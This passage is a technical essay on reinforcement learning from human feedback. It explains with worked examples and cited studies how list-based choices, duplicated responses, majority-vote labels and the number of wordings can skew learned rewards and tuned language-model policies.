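To show how this affects reward learning, Xu and colleagues use a simple population they call a dichotomy model, with two types of message and two types of person. Each person gives a reward of 1 to every message of their preferred type and 0 to the rest, and picks at random among the messages they like. For example, the messages could be conservative and liberal political commentary, with readers who want only their own side's.

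Suppose 60% of people prefer type A, and every list contains two messages of type A and one of type B. The 60% split evenly between the two A messages, so the choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With enough data, the logit model matches these shares exactly, which requires

r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

The less popular type gets the higher reward. If the list had contained one message of each type, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and type A's reward would have been higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

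In real data, the mix of messages varies from list to list. Xu and colleagues assume that the base model draws the m messages in each list independently, and that each message is type A with probability ζ. The reward model learns a single reward for each type.

A fraction p of people choose type A whenever the list contains both types, regardless of how many messages of each there are. If the two rewards were equal, the logit model would instead predict that people choose all m messages equally often, so type A's share of the choices would equal its share of the list. If p is smaller than type A's average share of the list, the logit model can fit the data only by giving type A the lower reward.

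Lists containing a single type provide no information about the gap between the two rewards, so only mixed lists count. Among those, the average share of type A is

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^m) / (1 − ζ^m − (1 − ζ)^m)

The denominator is the probability that a list is mixed. The numerator is type A's average share over all lists, minus the part that comes from lists containing nothing else. For pairs, the formula reduces to

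F(ζ) = ζ(1 − ζ) / (2ζ(1 − ζ)) = 1/2

and for triples to

F(ζ) = ζ(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ) / (3ζ(1 − ζ)) = (1 + ζ)/3

The more popular type always gets the higher reward when people compare pairs, but with longer lists, a type that the base model already favours needs more than a simple majority to get it. The table shows the share of people who must prefer type A for it to get the higher reward.

| Messages per list | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0.8 | ζ = 0.9 |
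|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

In the first column, the base model produces both types equally often, so the length of the list doesn't change which type comes out ahead, as in Yellott's example of coffee and tea. As lists get longer, the threshold approaches ζ, so a type that the base model produces 80% of the time would need the support of 80% of people to come out ahead. A base model that is already good at producing what most people want can therefore make the learned reward worse.

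Xu and colleagues prove that when p is below F(ζ) and lists have at least three messages, the tuned policy's probability of producing type A goes to zero as the data grows. Direct Preference Optimization minimises the same loss, so it produces the same policy.

They also ran simulations with p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8, averaging over 100 runs. Policies trained on pairs learned to produce the popular type almost all the time, while those trained on larger lists learned to produce the unpopular one. At these values the threshold for triples is exactly 0.6, so the two rewards tie in the limit, and the proof covers only lists of four or more.

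The collapse to zero depends partly on how Xu and colleagues set up the tuning. In their objective, the pull of the reward grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so with enough data even a tiny gap between rewards drives the lower-reward type to zero. With a fixed pull, the fall can be much smaller. Tuning multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(βr), where β is again the strength of the pull. (Xu and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, so in their notation a larger β means a weaker pull.) For lists of four with p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8, the fitted gap is about 0.30 in favour of type B. Type A would fall from 80% of responses to 75% at β = 1, 48% at β = 5 and about 1% at β = 20. If developers then drew new lists from the policy at 48%, the threshold would drop below one half, and the next round of fitting would favour type A again.

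River sentences made up about 80% of real responses to the request for a metaphor about time. If a developer collected choices from lists of four responses drawn in roughly those proportions, weaver sentences would get the higher reward even if 60% of people preferred river sentences to them.

### The experiment with four responses

Xu and colleagues then tested whether this happens to a neural reward model trained on real text. They sampled answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 mostly gave short answers, and GPT-4 mostly gave more informative ones. For each model, they set aside 100 responses for training and validation and another 100 for testing.

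One experiment used two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query in the first set contained one response from each model, while every query in the second contained one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, Xu and colleagues asked it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer (with probability 0.3) or as someone who wanted to learn more (with probability 0.7). These annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both training sets, so having three GPT-4 responses to choose from instead of one made hardly any difference. The dichotomy model assumes this, but Luce's IIA rules it out.

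Finally, they used each set to train a reward model built on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, tested it on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over three training runs. After training on pairs, the model almost always gave the GPT-4 response the higher score and agreed with the simulated annotators on around 70% of test pairs. After training on lists of four, it tended to give the GPT-3.5 response the higher score, and its accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

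In the lists of four, each of the three GPT-4 responses wins about 23% of the time (0.7/3), and the GPT-3.5 response wins 30% of the time. Under the logit formula, the best fit therefore gives GPT-3.5 a higher reward than GPT-4, by ln(0.30/0.233), or about 0.25. In the pairs, GPT-4 wins 70% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an annotator who picks a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5. If there are three informative responses and the annotator doesn't care which of them wins, the probability should stay at 2/5. Luce's IIA would lower it to 2/11. (The paper gives 2/3, but this must be a slip, since adding competitors can't raise an option's share in the logit model.)

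The experiment is good evidence that using a neural network doesn't fix the problem by itself. The network took the responses as input, so it could have learned that the three GPT-4 answers were alike. But the loss still counted them as three separate competing options, so learning the similarity would only have helped the network give all three the same reward, which was too low.

This result is weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice. Xu and colleagues report results for one question, though they say others gave similar results. They also chose the three-to-one mix themselves, and it puts the threshold at 75%, just above the 70% who preferred GPT-4. If 80% had preferred GPT-4, the fitted rewards would have been in the right order, although the gap between them would still have shrunk from 1.39 to 0.29.

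### When annotators see more than two responses

This particular error does not arise with pairs, which are still the usual format in RLHF research. Procaccia and colleagues define the input to an RLHF algorithm as the results of queries about pairs of options, whereas voting theory assumes full rankings. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) discusses RLHF in terms of the Bradley-Terry loss. People using Chatbot Arena also vote between two answers at a time. These examples cover only published research and one public site, and companies may collect other kinds of feedback from their own users.

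Some products offer longer lists of options. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a customer service worker. The worker picks one or writes their own, and the developer uses the choice to improve later suggestions. Such a system draws all its suggestions from a single model, so many are likely to be similar.

How much we can learn from an annotator's answer depends on the question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the choice set as every answer the annotator could have given. Comparing two responses allows two possible answers, picking one response out of four allows four, and ranking all four allows 24. The extra information in a ranking matters a great deal when responses are similar.

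### Turning a choice from a list into pairs

Since this error doesn't affect pairs, one could avoid it by converting each choice from a list into pairs and then fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Xu and colleagues suggest that this might give more robust results, but they don't test it and warn that it may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on how one converts the choices.

The simplest method is to record that the chosen response beat each of the others. Suppose a list has one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, and 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's style and are indifferent between its three responses.

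- When an annotator picks the GPT-3.5 response, which happens 30% of the time, it gets three wins over GPT-4 responses.
- When an annotator picks a GPT-4 response, which happens 70% of the time, that response gets only one win over GPT-3.5. Its other two wins are over GPT-4 responses, and they say nothing about which model is better.

On average, each list therefore produces 0.9 wins for GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 and 0.7 wins for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5, the less popular source, wins 56% of the comparisons between the two, and the Bradley-Terry model puts it ahead by ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25. The logit model gives the same gap when fitted to the original choices, so the conversion does not help.

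A developer might instead record only one pair per list, matching the chosen response with one of the others at random. This doesn't help either. A winning GPT-4 response is paired with the GPT-3.5 response only a third of the time, so the ratio of wins is again 9 to 7.

With full rankings, by contrast, an annotator who prefers GPT-4's style ranks all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 response, which gives GPT-4 three wins. An annotator who prefers GPT-3.5's style gives GPT-3.5 three wins. The table shows the average number of wins per list, counting only comparisons between the two sources.

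| How pairs are recorded | Wins for GPT-4 | Wins for GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response beats each of the others | 0.70 | 0.90 | 44% |
| Chosen response beats one other, drawn at random | 0.23 | 0.30 | 44% |
| Every pair in a full ranking | 2.10 | 0.90 | 70% |

Splitting full rankings into pairs recovers the true 70%, because every pair of responses appears exactly once in each ranking and its result depends only on how the annotator ranks those two. If annotators only pick a favourite, whether a pair enters the data depends on which response won, so a GPT-4 response that loses to another GPT-4 response is never compared with GPT-3.5.

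The same holds for lists of any length and mix. Suppose k of the m messages on a list are of the popular type, which a fraction p of people prefer. If the chosen message is recorded as beating each of the others, the popular type gets an average of p(m − k) wins over the other type, and the other type gets (1 − p)k wins over it. The popular type gets fewer wins if p is less than the average of k/m over the mixed lists. That average is F(ζ), so this conversion reverses the two rewards under the same conditions as the logit model.

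OpenAI's team split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs this way, so its data should not have had this bias. But the three comparisons with GPT-3.5 in the example come from a single annotator's judgement, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

The method of fitting the rankings also affects the learned rewards. A learner can treat a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks a favourite from all four responses, then from the remaining three, and so on. Applying the logit formula at every step assumes Luce's IIA again. In the example, the fitted rewards would put GPT-4 ahead but predict that it wins about 80% of pairs, when the true figure is 70%.

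Merging would work without any rankings. If the learner counts the three GPT-4 responses as one option, the choice is between two options with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner fits the correct gap of 0.85. But this requires knowing which responses belong together. In the experiment, they could be grouped by the model that wrote them, whereas four suggestions from a single model have no such labels.

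## Why duplicates change a reward fitted to pairwise comparisons

Duplicates can change a reward fitted to pairwise comparisons, even though using pairs avoids the error that longer lists cause. An option's fitted reward depends on how often it beats the options it is compared with, and adding a duplicate changes that set of options. Copying one answer can therefore reverse the order of two others, even with unlimited data and annotators who value the copy and the original equally.

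### The fitted reward follows the Borda score

Suppose there is a single prompt and a finite list of options, each of which can have any reward. For each comparison, the developer draws both options independently from the same distribution, and D(y) is the probability of drawing y. Suppose also that there are enough comparisons to know P(x over y), the rate at which annotators choose x over y, for every pair.

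Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so that the Bradley-Terry model predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). The average loss on a comparison between x and y is then

−P(x over y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(y over x) · log σ(r(y) − r(x))

To find the minimum, we differentiate with respect to r(x). The derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z) − 1, and the derivative of −log σ(−z) is σ(z). Weighting the first by P(x over y) and the second by 1 − P(x over y) leaves

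σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x over y)

This is the predicted win rate of x over y minus the actual one. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all the opponents x meets, each weighted by how often it comes up:

Σ D(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ D(y) · P(x over y), with both sums running over every y

The right-hand side is the Borda score of x. (If the developer draws x twice, that counts as half a win on both sides of the equation.) So the fitted rewards make each option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one.

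The ranking follows from this equation. Let f(t) = Σ D(y) · σ(t − r(y)) be the predicted average win rate of an option with reward t. This function is the same for every option and increases with t. Since f(r(x)) equals the Borda score of x, one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, and several later authors restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the ranking result to RLHF, where that assumption is doubtful. They point out that annotators' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input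 to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. A single fitted reward combines the choices from all these contexts by Borda score.

The result requires a finite best fit, which doesn't exist if one option wins every comparison, because the loss keeps falling as that option's reward rises. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty on squared rewards. Procaccia and colleagues show that when every pair counts equally, the penalty adds a multiple of r(x) to the predicted side of the equation, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

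Drawing the options independently also matters, because otherwise some options could mostly meet weak opponents. The fit would still match each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, but an option could win often without getting a high reward.

Real reward models are also neural networks, which can't set each option's reward separately. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where a reward that is linear in fixed features of the text puts y above x even though every annotator prefers x, which a Borda ranking would never do. The Borda result therefore describes the rewards that minimize the loss when the model is flexible enough, and a particular network may learn a different ranking.

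### Copying one option can reverse two others

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is sensitive to duplicates, using an example with three options and three types of annotator. The table shows exp(r) for each option. Each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, so they choose between two options with probabilities proportional to their exp(r) values.

| Option | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
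|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The rate at which a beats b is

0.4 · 100/110 + 0.3 · 10/11 + 0.3 · 1/101 ≈ 0.64

In the same way, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time. The majorities form a cycle, although each annotator has a consistent ranking.

Now add an exact clone of c. It has the same win rates against a and b as the original, and it ties with the original. The next table adds up each option's win rates against everything on the list, counting 0.5 against itself. (Dividing by the number of options gives the Borda score when the developer draws them all equally often.)

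| List | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| a, b, c and one copy of c | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| a, b, c and four copies of a | 3.59 | 2.94 | 3.61 |

With three options, a ranks first. Adding a copy of c raises b's total by 0.64 and a's by only 0.45, so b overtakes a, even though annotators still choose a over b 64% of the time. The fitted reward for a is about 0.12 higher than b's before the copy is added and about 0.10 lower afterward.

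The last row shows that copying an option can also hurt it. Annotators choose c over a slightly more than half the time, so each copy of a adds 0.55 to c's total but only 0.50 to a's. After four copies, c has the highest reward. Copying an option helps the options that do well against it.

Drawing c more often has the same effect as adding copies of it, because the list of options affects the Borda score only through D. If the developer draws a and b equally often, b overtakes a once c makes up more than about 42% of the draws. c's share is a third on the original list and a half after one copy is added.

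Sometimes a much smaller change is enough to reverse the order of two responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the draws from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This happens because those two are nearly tied head to head, at 49.8% to 50.2%, while the third loses noticeably more often to one of them than to the other.

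Shirali and colleagues also look for this effect in a Pew Research Center survey, in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a reward for each answer in three political groups and used those rewards to calculate Borda scores. When each answer was equally likely to be drawn, the third answer ranked first, although it was the second or third choice in each group. Shifting a fifth of the probability in the sampling distribution put a different answer first. They chose this question to illustrate the effect, and its win rates come from a choice model because respondents didn't compare pairs of answers. But the groups did disagree in the survey, and the researchers report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

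### Why the learner can't use average reward instead

One alternative is to rank options by their average reward across annotators, which doesn't depend on what else is on the list. In the example with a, b and c, the averages are about 2.53, 2.30 and 2.07, and adding copies of any option wouldn't change them.

But comparisons don't reveal these averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations whose members always choose the option they value more. Everyone values one option at 0. In the first population, half the people value a second option at 3 and the other half at −1, so its average is 1. In the second population, the values are 1 and −3, so the average is −1. The second option wins half its comparisons in both populations, so these results alone can't determine whether its average value is higher or lower than the first option's. Procaccia and colleagues prove a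 similar result for annotators whose choices follow Bradley-Terry models, and show that the error can be arbitrarily large.

More information about the annotators helps. Shirali and colleagues get an approximate correction from pairs of comparisons made by the same person. Without such information, the learner has only the win rates and has to combine them in some way.

### When duplicates do no harm

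Duplicates cause no distortion if a single Bradley-Terry model generated all the choices. In that case there are rewards r* for which P(x over y) = σ(r*(x) − r*(y)) for every pair. Setting r = r* makes the predicted win rate equal the actual one in each pair, so the weighted differences between them sum to zero whatever the weights D(y) are. The developer can therefore add any number of copies of an option without changing the gaps between rewards.

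Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the gaps between rewards never depend on sampling only if a single Bradley-Terry model describes all the win rates. They state the result for Direct Preference Optimization, which minimises the same loss. Suppose one set of rewards is the best fit for every sampling distribution. Then it must also be the best fit when the developer draws almost only x and y, where the fit has to match P(x over y) exactly. The same is true of every other pair, so a single Bradley-Terry model must describe all the win rates. If no such model exists, the sampling distribution determines which imperfect fit the learner ends up with, and collecting more data doesn't change that.

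A penalty on large rewards causes a small exception. Suppose the true gap between two options is 1, and the developer adds a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards. In the version of the loss that Procaccia and colleagues analyse, which counts each pair of options once, the fitted gap is about 0.80. Adding an exact clone of the worse option raises it to about 0.86, because the extra comparisons reduce the penalty's relative effect, but it can't change the order of the options.

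The order is safe under a weaker condition as well. The difference between the Borda scores of x and y is

Σ D(z) · (P(x over z) − P(y over z))

If x does at least as well as y against every opponent z, no choice of D can make this negative. But if y does better than x against some z, adding enough copies of z will put y ahead. In the example, copying c could reverse a and b because a does worse than b against c, even though a beats b head to head.

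Chen and colleagues prove that a related method, Identity Preference Optimization, ranks options correctly under any sampling if the comparisons satisfy a natural condition called strong transitivity. This condition requires the options to have an order from best to worst such that, if x is above y and y is above z, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. Identity Preference Optimization and the Bradley-Terry loss both rank options by Borda score, so the result also holds for the Bradley-Terry loss.

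Even then, duplicates can change the size of the gaps. Suppose three options have values 2, 1 and 0, and all annotators share these values but judge with Gaussian noise, scaled so that the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of 1. Their choices are strongly transitive, but Bradley-Terry can't fit them exactly because it assumes logistic noise. The best option beats the middle one 84% of the time, which on its own implies a gap of 1.67. These two options beat the worst one 98% and 84% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.09 between the top two. As more copies of the worst option are added, the fitted gap between the top two moves towards 2.09.

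So reversals need a disagreement that makes one option better against some opponents and worse against others. That disagreement can be between criteria as well as between people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that estimates a range of values for each response. The response's text accounted for 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. That suggests a single reward fits the combined choices poorly, so duplicates could distort it.

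### When annotators can tell the copies apart

In the example, the clone of c was exact, and annotators chose between it and the original at random, with equal probability. Paraphrases are not quite equal, and how much this matters depends on how annotators respond to small differences.

Procaccia and colleagues assume that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model and that similar texts have similar rewards. An annotator whose reward for one wording is 0.1 higher than for another chooses it only 52% of the time. As the wordings become more alike, their win rates against each other approach 50%, and an approximate clone behaves almost like an exact one.

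In the main model in Siththaranjan and colleagues, by contrast, an annotator always chooses the option with the higher value given the hidden context, and chooses at random with equal probability only if the values are exactly equal. A tiny difference that everybody notices therefore produces a win rate of 100%. Their framework can also represent noisy choices by treating the noise as part of the hidden context.

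In the earlier voting example, 60 voters prefer a to b, 40 prefer b to a, and a slightly worse b′ joins the list. The totals below for a and b, under both assumptions, again count 0.5 for an option against itself.

| Choice between b and b′ | Total for a | Total for b | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7 | 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4 | a ahead by 0.41 |
| Everybody chooses b | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7 | 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.9 | b ahead by 0.31 |

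In the first row, the gap is the same as it was before b′ was added. In the second, b gains from comparisons with b′, an inferior copy that it easily beats. As in the vote, b comes out ahead only if annotators choose it over b′ more than 80% of the time.

If all annotators followed a single Bradley-Terry model for the choice between b and b′, an 80% win rate would require a reward gap of 1.39, more than three times the original gap between a and b, so b′ would hardly be a near-copy. A near-copy could still lose that often, but only if annotators noticed a difference and mostly agreed about which version was better. A spelling mistake might be enough for careful annotators, who could almost all prefer the clean version while caring very little about the difference.

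### Giving identical texts one label is not enough

Giving every copy of c the same reward does not remove the distortion, because the usual loss has one term for each comparison. A neural reward model automatically gives copies the same reward when they are identical strings, and a developer could also give every copy the same label in the data.

Suppose the developer compares every pair on the list 100 times. Without the copy of c there are three pairs, so 300 comparisons. With the copy there are six pairs and 600 comparisons. After relabelling, they look like this:

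| Pair | Before the copy | After the copy, with one label for c |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100 | 100 |
| a and c | 100 | 200 |
| b and c | 100 | 200 |
| c and itself | – | 100 |

The 100 comparisons of c with itself no longer affect the fit, but a and b are each compared with c twice as often as with each other. Option a wins about 154 of its 300 comparisons and option b wins about 164 of its 300, so b still gets the higher reward. Relabelling reduces the number of options from four to three but leaves the fit exactly the same.

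The developer also has to change the weights to restore the original fit, for example by counting each comparison between c and another option as half a comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest combining the data of exact clones before fitting, which is enough with their version of the loss. That loss contains one win rate for each pair of options, however many comparisons went into it, so pooling the two copies of c leaves three pairs with equal weight. Pooling the labels does not equalize the weights if the loss adds up individual comparisons.

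Combining exact clones also leaves paraphrases separate. To handle paraphrases, Procaccia and colleagues propose a loss that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours.

### Labels decided by majority vote

According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems collect several judgements of each pair and train only on the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as noise. In the equations above, this replaces every win rate above one half with 1 and every win rate below one half with 0.

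With majority labels, an option's Borda score becomes the share of opponents it beats by a majority, so the fitted reward ranks options by Copeland's rule. Copeland's rule isn't independent of clones either, and majority labels can increase a duplicate's effect.

In the example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so with majority labels each option has one win and all three get the same reward. Adding a copy of c gives b two wins, leaves a with one, and gives each c one win and one tie. The fitted reward of b is then about 1.06 higher than a's. With the original choices, the same copy changed the gap between a and b by only 0.22. The change is larger with majority labels because they turn c's 55% win over a into a 100% win, which the copy of c then repeats.

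Majority labels do help in the case with 60 and 40 voters, where a beats both b and b′, while b beats only b′. Option a therefore stays ahead even if everybody chooses b over b′. An option that beats every other option always comes first under Copeland's rule, and adding clones of its rivals doesn't change that. Clones can decide the result only when no option beats all the others, as in the cycle between a, b and c.

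### A test with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether duplicates affect a neural reward model trained on text. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both to write descriptions of Paris and to play the annotators. Each description focused on food, art or romance, and the simulated annotators had tastes modelled on the example with a, b and c:

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
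|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For every comparison in the first dataset, they drew two topics at random, possibly the same one twice, and had the model write a new description for each. Then they drew an annotator type and asked the model to choose as that type would. They built the second dataset the same way, but added "restaurants" alongside food, making four topics. The annotators' instructions didn't change.

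The reward model was a small neural network that took an embedding of each description as its input. After training on the first dataset, it gave romance the highest average reward. After training on the second, it gave art the highest. This is what the theory predicts, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. (The reweighted loss that they propose kept romance on top in both cases.)

The experiment goes beyond the theory. Almost every description was new, so the training data never repeated a comparison of the same pair, and it didn't label restaurants and food as related. The network could detect the similarity from the embeddings, but the ranking still changed, because food-like texts made up half of the second dataset instead of a third, and art beats them more often than romance does.

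The study provides only limited evidence about real reward models, though. It covers one request and used a language model in place of human annotators. Procaccia and colleagues set up the tastes and topics so that a duplicate would matter, and they say that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not fall into such distinct categories.

The datasets are also fairly small for the effect they are meant to show. Procaccia and colleagues averaged over 20 training runs and argue that variance alone can't explain the change. But if the simulated annotators always followed their stated tastes, and a comparison within a topic counts as half a win, romance should win 53% of its comparisons in the first dataset and art 50%. In the second, art should win 55% and romance 50%. The gap between the two topics therefore shifts by about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard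 error of the gap in each dataset is between 2.5 and 3 points, so the shift is roughly twice its standard error. Repeating the experiment with newly drawn datasets would make the result more convincing.

### How common near-duplicates are

The theory doesn't establish how often these effects occur in practice, and Procaccia and colleagues leave open how common clones are in real preference data.

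Near-duplicates are likely to be common. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model usually concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer to a given prompt, so samples differ in surface features such as length or the order of an explanation. The number of versions of each answer in the data depends on how the developer samples and filters responses, and may have little to do with what people prefer.

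About 80% of the responses to the request for a metaphor about time mentioned a river. If a developer drew pairs at random from such a collection, about 65% would contain two river responses, and most of the rest would compare a river response with something else. Very few pairs would compare two of the rarer metaphors.

The order of the rarer metaphors would then depend mainly on how often annotators choose each one over a river. Suppose 80% of draws are rivers, 14% are weavers and 6% are sculptors. Annotators choose the sculptor over the river 45% of the time, the weaver over the river 40% of the time, and the weaver over the sculptor 60% of the time. The fitted reward puts the sculptor above the weaver. If the developer drew the three metaphors equally often, the weaver would rank above the sculptor.

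A developer therefore needs to know how annotators disagree as well as how many near-duplicates there are. Ten thousand paraphrases do no harm if one Bradley-Terry model describes everybody's choices, but a single extra copy can change the winner if annotators disagree as they do about a, b and c. To estimate the damage in a real dataset, a developer would have to group the responses by meaning, measure the win rates between the groups, and check whether the ranking changes when each group gets equal weight.

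## How the number of wordings affects what the policy says

A tuned language model can give one answer far more often than another even if the reward model rates them equally. The policy assigns a probability to each string of text, and an answer's probability is the sum over all its wordings, so an answer might be more likely simply because it can be worded in many ways. Whether this happens depends mainly on the term in the training objective that keeps the policy from maximizing reward alone.

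Even before any tuning, a model's most likely string may not express its most likely answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, and then each takes probability from the other. Suppose a model gives ten river sentences 6% each and one weaver sentence 40%. The weaver sentence is the most likely string, but river is the most likely answer, at 60%. This can distort the score on a multiple-choice test that takes the model's most likely option as its answer. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this can't happen if the strings outside the listed choices have less total probability than the gap between the top two choices.

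### Why a KL penalty ignores the number of wordings

With a KL penalty towards the base model, the best policy is π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(βr(y)). Take a response with reward r and base probability b, and split it into two responses that have the same reward and divide the base probability into b₁ and b₂. Their combined weight is

b₁ · exp(βr) + b₂ · exp(βr) = (b₁ + b₂) · exp(βr) = b · exp(βr)

The weights of the two new responses add up to the weight of the original response. No other response's weight has changed, so the sum Z, which weights are divided by to get probabilities, is the same, and the two new responses together are exactly as likely as the original. Repeating the split gives the same result for any number of wordings.

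Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, prove this more generally by grouping responses into classes. Let Q(j) be the base model's total probability for class j, and T(j) the tuned policy's total. The KL divergence then separates into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = KL(T ‖ Q) + Σ T(j) · KL(π within j ‖ π_base within j)

If every response in a class has the same reward, moving probability within the class doesn't change the expected reward. The best policy therefore keeps the base model's proportions within each class, which makes the second part zero, its minimum. The best class totals then follow a formula that doesn't include the number of wordings, T(j) ∝ Q(j) · exp(βR(j)), where R(j) is the reward of class j.

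Song and Zhu also checked this formula against real training. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to choose an agent's next step in two small tasks, then drew 4,096 samples from each starting point. The predicted and measured changes in each choice's probability had a correlation of 0.76 in one task and 0.89 in the other. To get this fit, they had to assume that the reward had about a third of the effect it would have in ideal training. The model answered with codes for the next step, so the experiment supports the formula for class totals but hardly tests it for paraphrases.

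Training ran for eight rounds, each using the policy from the previous round as its new reference. In ideal training, this is the same as one round with the reward weighted eight times as heavily. Splitting still has no effect on the totals, but any error in the reward is also weighted eight times as heavily.

Those errors matter because the proof requires equal rewards. Suppose river and weaver each start at 50% and should receive the same reward, but the reward model rates one of two equally common river sentences 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low. The errors average zero, yet river's total rises to 53% at β = 1, 86% at β = 5 and 99% at β = 10, because the exponential raises the overrated sentence's weight more than it lowers the underrated one's. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers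 typically use penalties equivalent to a β between 10 and 100.

A noisy reward model may overrate or underrate an answer that has a single wording, but it will almost certainly overrate some wordings of an answer that has a thousand. Strong optimization for reward moves the policy towards those overrated wordings, so the number of wordings can matter even under a KL penalty.

The KL penalty also preserves inequalities among wordings. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two responses have equal rewards, tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, however weak the penalty. Slocum and colleagues argue that tuning would make a model choose one of two synonyms almost every time, even if people have no strong preference. This happens only if people have at least a slight preference. If the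 synonyms start out equally likely and people choose one of them 52% of the time, the policy uses that one 69% of the time at β = 10 and over 99.9% at β = 100. If people are exactly indifferent, the policy keeps using each synonym 50% of the time.

### Why an entropy bonus favours answers with many wordings

Another way to keep a policy from settling on one response is to reward it for spreading its probability out. The usual measure of spread is entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y), and the objective becomes

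(average reward under π) + (1/β) · H(π)

This is a KL penalty with a different reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity that connects them:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π₀(y)

If the reference π₀ gives every string the same probability, the last sum is a constant, and maximising entropy is the same as staying close to π₀. The best policy is then π(y) ∝ exp(βr(y)). An answer with n wordings of equal reward has a total weight of n · exp(βr). If river has nine wordings, weaver has one, and all ten have equal rewards, river gets 90% of their combined probability, whatever β is.

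The earlier proof doesn't apply here because a new wording no longer takes its reference probability from an existing one. Under a uniform reference, every wording has the same probability, so an answer with nine wordings starts with nine times the probability of an answer with one.

Having n wordings has the same effect as adding a bonus of log(n)/β to the answer's reward. For nine wordings, the bonus is 2.2 at β = 1 and 0.22 at β = 10. But the number of wordings can grow exponentially with length. If a writer has two equally good choices for each word, another hundred words multiply the number of wordings by 2¹⁰⁰, which adds about 6.9 to the bonus even at β = 10. There are even more meaningless strings, so an entropy bonus without a base model would be a poor way to tune a language model.

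Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) found the same problem in agents that choose actions, in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*. If several actions lead to the same next state, an agent can raise its entropy by varying its actions without changing what happens next. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. For text, the counterpart would be rewarding entropy over answers, which would give river and weaver 50% each.

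Changing the reward can also reintroduce counting by string. GX-Chen and colleagues want tuned models to produce good responses that the base model rarely writes, so they raise the rewards of those responses until the best policy gives every good response the same probability. A rare weaver sentence can then become as likely as a common river sentence. But if there are nine good river sentences and one good weaver sentence, the policy again answers river 90% of the time, even if the base model produced the two answers equally often.

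### Between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty

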